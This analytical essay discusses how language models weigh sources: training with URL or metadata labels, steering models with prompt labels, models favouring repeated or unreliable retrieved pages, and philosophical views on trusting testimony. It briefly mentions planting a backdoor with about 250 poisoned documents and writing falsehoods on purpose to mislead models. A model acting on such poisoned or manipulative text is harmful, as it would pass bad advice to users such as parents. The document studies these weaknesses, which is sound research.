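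The benefit of adding addresses may come mainly from grouping similar documents, rather than from the model learning which sites to believe. When Gao and colleagues replaced each address with a random string, so that all Wikipedia pages shared one meaningless label, the average was again 56.7. Short topic descriptions written by a language model did almost as well, at 56.6. A model could still have learned from the pages themselves which random strings were reliable, as Pythia did with the tags, but topic descriptions would not help it do that.

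Later studies disagree about which labels help. *URLs Help, Topics Guide* (2025) compared web addresses, quality scores and broad topic labels, and found that only the addresses made training faster. A model trained with addresses needed 60 billion tokens to reach scores that otherwise took 100 billion. *Beyond URLs* (2025) found the same speedup from finely graded quality scores but none from coarse ones placed before the text. Gao and colleagues likewise got less benefit from labels as coarse as "org". A simple mark of "reliable" or "doubtful" may therefore do little to speed up training, regardless of its effect on what the model believes.

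Labels can also do harm. *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (2025) examined artificial languages with known rules. Models trained with labels were worse than those trained without them at identifying the kind of text from a short prompt, and caught up only when the prompt was long. A model that always receives a label gets little practice at inferring the source from a few words, and many questions to a chatbot are only a few words long.

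Li, Cai and Shen (2026), in *KoCo*, used labels closer to a judgement of reliability. A small language model labelled each document by kind of source, kind of content and how long the information was likely to stay valid. A page might be labelled as academic, a reference work and "evergreen". They then trained Gao and colleagues' 1.6-billion-parameter model on another 8 billion tokens. Trained with these labels, the model averaged 53.5 on ten tests, compared with 51.6 when trained on the same text without them and 52.4 when trained on a more strictly filtered selection.

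Leaving out the part of the label that named the source barely changed the average, which went from 53.48 to 53.43. The labelling model also relies on a page's address and text, so it might well label a hoax from an invented institute as academic, making the hoax seem more credible.

At least one large released model was trained on labelled documents. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) reports that each training document was preceded by labels for its content type, language, subject and source, and cites earlier evidence that this makes training more efficient.

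### Choosing a label when the model is in use

A user's question has no source website to name in a label, so a developer who trains with labels has to decide what to do when there is none. When Gao and colleagues trained a model only on labelled text and tested it without labels, its average score fell to 50.3, well below that of the model that had never seen a label. Ending the training with a stretch of unlabelled text prevents this drop.

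The other option is to add a label to the prompt. Without a label or examples, Gao and colleagues' model answered 54.7% of a set of common-sense questions correctly. This rose to 60.9% when the prompt began with the address of a trivia site, and fell to 53.6% with 4chan's address. Beginning the prompt with Wikipedia's address made the model's output less toxic. KoCo's score on TruthfulQA rose from 36.6 to 40.4 with a label chosen for that test, but a chosen web address slightly lowered the score of the model KoCo started from.

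Addresses that Gao and colleagues made up, such as factquizmaster.com, also improved results. This is convenient for developers, but a label in the prompt is only text, so anyone who can write in the prompt can supply one.

Even without an explicit label, a prompt can change the model's guess about the source. *Steerable by Design* (2026) expresses this as a sum over possible sources f:

p(next word | text so far) = Σ p(next word | text so far, f) × p(f | text so far)

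In an invented example, "safe" follows "for newborns, honey is" 1% of the time in medical reference works and 60% of the time on home-remedy sites. If the text so far is 90% likely to come from a reference work and 10% likely to come from a remedy site, the probability of "safe" is 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.6, or about 7%. If a parent begins with a few enthusiastic sentences about natural remedies, and this raises the probability of a remedy site to 80%, the probability of "safe" rises to 48%. A fixed label for a reference work would keep it at 1%.

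*Steerable by Design* proposes feeding labels to the model through a separate channel that prompt text cannot alter. Its labels describe features of the text that follows, but the same channel could presumably carry source labels.

### Weighing sources in a prompt

Chatbots often search the web and place the pages they find in the prompt, each with its address. Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, tested how 13 open models with 3 to 72 billion parameters handle such pages when they conflict. They gave each model two tables with different values for one fact about an invented person, building or event, and asked which value was right. They then attributed the tables to invented sources and measured the change:

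preference = P(answer A, with sources) − P(answer A, without sources)

Suppose a model chooses between answers A and B, and gives A a probability of 50% when neither has a source. If that probability rises to 65% when A is attributed to a government agency and B to a social media user, the model's preference for the agency is 15 percentage points.

All 13 models favoured a table with a named source over one without. They generally preferred government agencies to newspapers, and newspapers to private individuals and social media users. Eleven of the 13 preferred both agencies and newspapers to either kind of individual. The models also favoured newspapers with larger circulations and users with more followers. Whether these preferences are good depends on the case, since an individual can be right about something an institution gets wrong.

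When Schuster and colleagues showed the social media user's table twice and the government's once, the models switched their preference to the social media version, with an average shift of about 30 points. Two tables from two different users produced a shift of about 34 points. When one table named both users, which kept the number of supporters the same without repeating the text, the shift was only about 6 points. The models therefore responded mainly to repeated text and hardly at all to the number of sources behind it.

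Telling the models to assess credibility and ignore repetition helped, but usually not enough. Fine-tuning a small model, Gemma 3 with 4 billion parameters, worked better. The researchers trained a copy of the model to answer prompts with a repeated table as the original had answered them without the repetition. Combined with an instruction to consider credibility, this cut the effect of repetition by up to 79% and preserved at least 72% of the original preferences. It also worked for kinds of source absent from the fine-tuning data. They tested it only on tables with a choice of two answers, so it might work less well on web pages that repeat a claim in different words.

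*The SMeL Test* (Ahdritz and Kleiman, 2025), short for Synthetic Media Literacy Test, examines whether models leave out information from sources they have reason to distrust. Ahdritz and Kleiman had a language model write documents in the style of various websites about invented agencies, crimes and disasters. They mixed these with irrelevant pages, gave every page a web address, and told the models being tested to ignore untrustworthy sources. The table shows how often models used information from 4chan in three situations. In the second column, any answer other than the encyclopedia's, including "I don't know", counted as an error.

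| Model | Only 4chan has an answer | 4chan contradicts *Encyclopaedia Britannica* | Summary using both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 90.5% | 18.3% | 45.7% |
| GPT-4o | 99.5% | 10.3% | 19.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 37.3% | 2.7% | 6.7% |
| o4-mini | 95.8% | 1.3% | 23.7% |
| o3 | 99.2% | 1.3% | 40.7% |

The models could rank the sources correctly when asked, and most of them usually chose the encyclopedia when the two sources conflicted. When they had no better source, four of the five repeated 4chan's claims at least 90% of the time, despite the instruction to admit that they did not know. Gemini 2.5 Pro repeated them 37% of the time. The last three models in the table reason at length before they answer, which helped them a great deal with contradictions but not reliably with the other tasks. In one case, Gemini noted that a piece of fan fiction was not a factual source and then included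 a grant programme from it in the summary.

The models made more errors on real news articles than on invented documents. Ahdritz and Kleiman paired Reuters reports with articles on the same events from unreliable sites, and inserted conflicting details such as the colour of someone's shirt. GPT-4o's error rate was 28.8%, compared with an average of 20.3% on the equivalent invented documents, and Gemini's was 24.0%, compared with 9.3%. The articles from Reuters and the unreliable sites were similar in style, which may explain the difference. If so, a chatbot would have more trouble dismissing the honey hoax than a rant on 4chan.

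These models date from 2024 and 2025. Current ones may do better, but newer evidence on a related problem is not very encouraging. In *ConflictScore*, Liu, Halfaker and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5.4 Mini, GPT-5.4 Nano and Qwen3-32B conflicting documents on 100 contested questions. About half of the claims in the models' answers were supported by some documents and contradicted by others, and asking for balance made little difference. The study did not vary how reliable the documents were.

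### Facts without their sources

In a prompt, the source is next to the claim, and a model can reason about both before it answers. Ordinary training includes no such step, and the label may not remain available afterwards. Krasheninnikov and colleagues trained simple classifiers on Pythia's internal activations as it answered questions about an alias, to find out whether they revealed which tag the definition had carried. With the usual word order, in which the tag came first, the classifiers failed. The tag seems to have affected how the model absorbed the definition without leaving a record that it could consult later. (When the alias came before the tag, the classifiers succeeded.)

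A model could be good at judging pages in a prompt and still repeat a hoax from its training data, because it no longer has the source. When asked a medical question, a chatbot with web search might find a better page and correct itself, but only if it runs a search and gives that page more weight than what it learned in training.

*DebugLM* (2026) describes a way to train a model to name the dataset behind an answer whenever a special token appears in the prompt. If the model recommended honey for a newborn, the developer could find out which dataset the advice came from and then filter that dataset. The model identifies only the dataset, so someone would still have to find the bad advice in it.

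## Should a learned system share human credulity?

Source labels might let a model learn to doubt some of its training text, but it is not obvious how much the model should doubt. Philosophers have a similar dispute about *testimony*, which is what people learn from what others say. Some hold that a listener may believe a speaker unless she has a reason not to, while others hold that the listener needs some evidence that the speaker is reliable.

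### Believing without a reason

The Scottish philosopher Thomas Reid thought that people trust one another by nature. In a work of 1764, reprinted in *The Philosophy of Reid*, he describes two complementary tendencies: the *principle of veracity*, which inclines people to tell the truth, and the *principle of credulity*, which inclines them to believe what others tell them. He thought that even great liars tell the truth a hundred times for every lie, and that credulity is unlimited in children until they encounter lies and stays fairly strong throughout life.

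Reid's evidence is how trust changes with age. Children trust most, and experience makes them more careful. If people trusted others because experience had shown others to be reliable, trust would grow with experience instead. Small children would believe nothing, so nobody could teach them anything, and the wisest people would be the most credulous. Reid adds that most people could not find reasons for believing even a thousandth of what they hear, so if they believed nothing without a reason, they would lose nearly everything they learn from others.

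Reid compares credulity to the expectation that the future will resemble the past, which also leads children into mistakes. A child who has burnt himself avoids fire, but he also runs away from the surgeon who inoculated him. Reid thinks it is better for the child to fear the surgeon than to have no fear of fire.

The philosopher Tyler Burge defends a modern version, the *Acceptance Principle*, which entitles a person to accept any intelligible statement that someone presents as true, unless there are stronger reasons not to. Graham (2016), in *Sincerity and the Reliability of Testimony*, reconstructs Burge's argument. Intelligible speech is a sign of a rational source, because producing it takes beliefs, intentions and reasons. Rationality is a sign of truth, because rational beings mostly have true beliefs. Intelligible speech is therefore a sign of truth.

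Lying is an obvious difficulty because it can be rational. Burge replies that reason's function is to present the truth, whatever anyone's interests are. A liar's reason is therefore partly failing, and a listener may presume that this is not happening. Graham accepts the principle for the sake of argument but doubts that reason alone can support it. Something can have a function and usually fail to perform it. A rabbit's sense of danger may make it run from nothing more often than from a fox and still keep it alive. Reason might likewise present the truth just often enough to be useful.

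### Needing a reason

Hume, in *Of Miracles*, argues that people trust testimony only because they have found that reports usually match the facts. Their trust should therefore vary with their experience. He thinks they should be suspicious when, for example, witnesses contradict one another, are few, or have an interest in what they say. An unusual claim also needs stronger testimony. Hume thought an Indian prince reasoned correctly when he refused to believe the first reports of frost, although the reports were true.

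Fricker (1994), in *Against Gullibility*, calls a general right to trust speakers "an epistemic charter for the gullible and undiscriminating". On her account, a speaker is trustworthy about a particular statement if she is sincere and competent on the subject. False statements are common, especially on some subjects, so the fact that someone said something is not enough reason to believe it. She argues that a listener should always assess the speaker to some degree, but that as part of this assessment the listener may sometimes presume sincerity and competence when nothing suggests otherwise.

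Fricker's opponents reply that a listener can never begin this assessment. To check whether Alice is reliable, she might ask Bill, but then she has to check Bill. Fricker agrees that nobody could confirm the reliability of testimony in general this way, because children get their language and their picture of the world by simple trust. But an adult needs only some evidence about one speaker on one occasion, and often has it.

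Burge and Fricker are closer than they seem. Burge's listener must stop believing when she has a good reason to doubt, and Fricker's may often believe when she finds no sign of trouble. The two disagree about whether she must keep looking for such signs, but both would fault her for ignoring a plain warning. Models did roughly that when Slocum and colleagues trained them on documents explicitly labeled as false. The models still treated plausible claims in those documents as true, which made them more credulous than even Burge's principle allows.

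### The case for accepting by default

Reid and Burge were writing about people. An argument of the same kind for a learned system has to be reconstructed, and it needs three premises:

- A system that has only begun to learn cannot check most claims.
- Most of the claims it meets are true.
- Doubting everything would lose more than it saved.

At the start of training, a model cannot check any claim, because its parameters are random numbers and it has no knowledge to compare the claim with. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* discusses someone who finds a notebook dropped by aliens, written in what looks like English, which reports that tigers have eaten some of the aliens' friends. She has no particular reason to believe or doubt the report. An untrained model is in the same position with every page it reads.

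Once trained, a model can give more weight to sources that have agreed with other text, and it is less likely to adopt implausible claims. Some philosophers hold that children may trust what they are told without reasons, but that adults need reasons. By the same reasoning, a developer might train a model on carefully chosen text first and add doubtful text once the model has learned enough to detect some of the conflicts with the earlier text.

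Decent evidence supports the premise that most claims are true. Porot and Mandelbaum describe most testimony as "boringly veridical", and in Mohri and colleagues' brief search, over 90% of the pages that took a side on three science subjects were right. But a general average may be a poor guide to a particular claim. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that your friends are probably very reliable about which music they like and less reliable about politics. For the honey hoax, the relevant average is the share of true claims among formal articles about feeding babies. Burge's reasoning is also somewhat weaker when programs can write intelligible pages, although a program trained on mostly true text may write mostly true pages.

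The argument that doubt is too demanding is convincing only against doubting everything, since a system could check some claims and accept the rest. Michaelian (2010), in *In defence of gullibility*, argues from research on lie detection that monitoring speakers is no more reliable than trusting them blindly. If models' checks were equally poor, checking would help them little. But a model can compare a claim with far more text than any listener could remember, so its checks need not be as bad as people's.

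### The case against

People can afford some credulity because of the conditions in which they live. The opposing argument, also a reconstruction, is that a trained system lacks several of these protections:

- People can correct a belief later.
- They usually know who is speaking.
- One person's mistake reaches few others.
- Few people compose lies for one particular listener.

A user who corrects a chatbot usually changes only that conversation, but a company that runs its own model can use a single update to correct the answers every user receives. Someone who has started a rumour cannot correct everyone who heard it in one step, and a company that has released its model's weights cannot update every copy.

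Losing the source is a more serious problem, and it affects users as well as models. *AI as a Partner in Learning about, Doing, and Engaging with Science* (2026) observes that people can trace a human claim back to whoever first made it, and that a language model "severs that chain". A parent who found the honey hoax herself could look up the institute, but if a chatbot gave her the same advice in its own words, she wouldn't know there was an institute to look up. A chatbot that searches the web and cites its pages avoids part of this problem.

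A model's larger audience does not by itself show that the model should be less credulous than a person. A model with a million users spreads its correct answers as well as its mistakes. If every false belief does the same harm and every true one the same good, a larger audience multiplies the harm and the good equally. The argument works only if it is worse for many people to share one mistake than for the same number to make different ones.

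A large audience gives people a reason to write falsehoods for the model, and Souly and colleagues needed only 250 documents to plant a backdoor. Hume describes how the false prophet Alexander began his career in Paphlagonia, where nobody was well enough informed to expose him, and how his fame eventually reached the emperor Marcus Aurelius. Someone who wanted to plant a claim in a model would similarly do well to choose a subject that few pages discuss. This weakens the case for default acceptance. Deceivers gain more from writing falsehoods when a system believes claims readily, so the share of claims that are true depends partly on how the system treats them.

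### When acceptance pays

Much of this dispute is about quantities. Suppose that a true belief brings a benefit b, that a false one has a cost c, and that a share p of the claims are true. Accepting a claim brings p × b on average and costs (1 − p) × c, so acceptance pays when

p > c / (b + c)

The table sets b at 1. The last column is the average benefit of accepting a claim minus the average cost.

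| True claims | Cost of a false belief | Share needed | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 10 | 90.9% | +0.45 |
| 95% | 30 | 96.8% | −0.55 |
| 99% | 30 | 96.8% | +0.69 |

Accepting claims from the same text can therefore be right for questions about capital cities and wrong for questions about feeding newborns. A filter can change whether acceptance is right by raising the share of true claims. Raising it from 95% to 99% without losing any true claims would require removing about four fifths of the false ones. A filter for good writing could instead lower the share. In the invented pool of pages about honey, keeping only the well-written ones lowered it from 98% to 90%, which is just too low for acceptance even when c is 10.

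The same arithmetic shows when vigilance is worth having. Take a listener who believes 75% of true statements and rejects 35% of false ones, as in the earlier example about detecting lies. If 95% of statements are true, her average gain is

0.95 × 0.75 − 0.05 × 0.65 × c = 0.7125 − 0.0325c

When c is 10, this comes to about 0.39, so she would do better to believe everything and gain 0.45. Her checking is better than blind trust only when c is above about 13.6, and above about 21.9 she would do better to believe nothing. A check that passed 95% of true statements and stopped 80% of false ones would be better than blind trust whenever c is above about 1.2, and would still gain 0.60 when c is 30. So Michaelian's conclusion depends on how bad the checks are. These figures also leave out the effort of checking, which could be large for trillions of tokens.

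### What the rule leaves out

The rule gives withheld judgement a value of zero. In practice, a chatbot that admits it does not know might send a parent to her doctor, which is useful, or to a worse website. If withholding has a value w, acceptance pays only when

p > (c + w) / (b + c)

With b = 1, c = 10 and w = 0.5, the share of claims that must be true for accepting them to be worthwhile rises from 90.9% to 95.5%, so a 95% chance of being true is no longer enough.

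Belief also comes in degrees. Hume wrote that a wise man "proportions his belief to the evidence". A model could likewise give a claim a probability of 95% and decide whether that is high enough to rely on only when someone asks a question, since the harm a mistake would do is often unclear until then. For example, a false claim about honey would do far more harm in an infant's feeding plan than in a short story.

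The rule also ignores whether mistakes occur together. Suppose that 1,000 parents consult 1,000 independent sources, each with a 95% chance of being right about honey. About 50 parents will get bad advice, but they will know plenty of others who can correct them. If all 1,000 instead ask one model with the same chance of being right, there is a 5% chance that they all get bad advice. The average number of misled parents is 50 either way, so the rule treats the two cases alike. Most people would prefer the first arrangement, because its mistakes are easier to notice.

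Sources can also make the same mistake. Suppose a claim has an even chance of being true, and three websites each get such claims right 80% of the time. If all three support it independently, the odds in its favour are 64 to 1 (4 × 4 × 4), a probability of 98.5%, and accepting it is worthwhile even when c is 30. If two of the sites copied the third, the odds are only 4 to 1, a probability of 80%, and accepting it is not worthwhile even when c is only 10. Reid made a similar point about witnesses, whose agreement is much stronger evidence when they could not have colluded. A system that counts pages without noticing copies will overestimate p.

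### Copying people who are vigilant

To ask whether a model should share human credulity is to assume that people are credulous. If Sperber and colleagues are right that people constantly check what others tell them, imitating people means building those checks into the model.

*Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026) reports over a million trials in which six models reliably detected fabricated statistics in isolation but treated them as valid when combining several sources. The models endorsed a source even when they had noted in their reasoning that its statistic was fabricated.

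People seem to weigh advice quite well in some settings. *Under the Influence* (2026) cites research in which their judgements best matched an ideal statistical model of a listener who considers what the adviser knows and wants. It also cites evidence that listeners fail to guard against speakers who exploit the way listeners interpret them, so a learned system that copied human vigilance perfectly would have the same weakness.

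Source labels provide only the speaker's record, which is part of what such a listener uses. Fricker thinks a record is useful, but that understanding why the speaker said something is better. If the site that published the hoax also sells honey, that is a reason for suspicion even if its earlier articles were all accurate.

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) proposes a way to separate a claim from the fact that somebody made it. The system represents a contested claim as "agent A asserts x", which can be true even if x is false, and estimates the probability of x separately. If a hoax page claimed that honey was good for newborns, the system would learn that the page made the claim but could still assign the claim a very low probability. Most text outside mathematics and formal science consists of people's assertions, so the system would often have to infer the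 facts behind them. The paper claims that this can work but says the claim still needs testing.

Even a good account of human belief would not settle how to build a model. Burge's principle concerns what a person is entitled to believe, and it depends on speakers being reliable in normal conditions, roughly those in which people's ability to understand speech developed. Someone who unknowingly moves to a town full of liars is still entitled to believe them until she has a reason to doubt them. This is a sensible view of when to blame people for their mistakes, but a parent who asks a chatbot whether her baby can eat honey needs the right answer, because an excusable mistake would harm the baby as much as any other.

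### Doubt in the filter or in the model

A developer can remove doubtful text before training, or keep it and try to train the model to treat it as unreliable. For example, one model might be trained only on textbooks, and another on everything in the crawl, with source labels. A user could then show each model the polished honey hoax and ask whether to follow its advice.

The textbook model should do well, because a textbook on infant health will contain the correct warning. But if the hoax is about a new supplement that no textbook mentions, the model has little to judge it by except its style, and nearly every formal article about a medical trial in its training text described a real one. Reid said that children's credulity is unlimited until they encounter deceit, and this model's training text contains hardly any. Similarly, Longpre and colleagues found that strictly filtering out toxic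 text made models much worse at recognising disguised abuse.

The labelled model has trained on many polished falsehoods and on articles that exposed them, so it might detect that the trial has no named researchers and that nobody else mentions the institute. But a new website has no track record to draw on, and the evidence on how models treat doubtful sources is not very encouraging. The model may also have absorbed older hoaxes, which it could repeat even without a web page in the prompt. The textbook model cannot repeat a hoax that was never in its training text, although it can still make up a falsehood. I would guess that the labelled model handles unfamiliar hoaxes better and the textbook model handles familiar ones better, but both models are imaginary, and the outcome would depend on how well the labels worked.

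A filter must also judge each page before anyone knows how people will use the model. It applies one threshold to a page that might later inform a short story or a feeding plan, whereas a model that had learned both the claim and its source could require more evidence for the feeding plan. However, filtering does not rely on the model to apply that extra scrutiny. The models in *Trust, but Don't Verify* relied on fabricated statistics even though they could detect them.

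Another objection to filters is that they hide their makers' judgements. A parent can ask why and disagree if a chatbot tells her that home-remedy sites are unreliable about honey, but if a filter removed those sites from the training data, the chatbot's answer won't show that anyone judged them. The chatbot may also be unable to explain her grandmother's reasons for recommending honey, or what is wrong with them. On political and religious questions, removing one side could make an unresolved dispute look settled.

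This objection is fair, but moving doubt into the model does not fully answer it. Somebody has to choose the labels, and a label such as "academic" is a judgement, though a web address is much less of one. What a model learns from the labels is spread across billions of parameters that nobody can simply read. A developer could make a filter's judgements easier to examine than the model's by publishing the filter's rules and a list of the sites it removed, but Stranisci and Hardmeier found that developers have become less open about how they filter. A developer who wanted users to be able to question its judgements could remove obvious spam, keep disputed pages with their addresses, and publish a list of anything else it removed.
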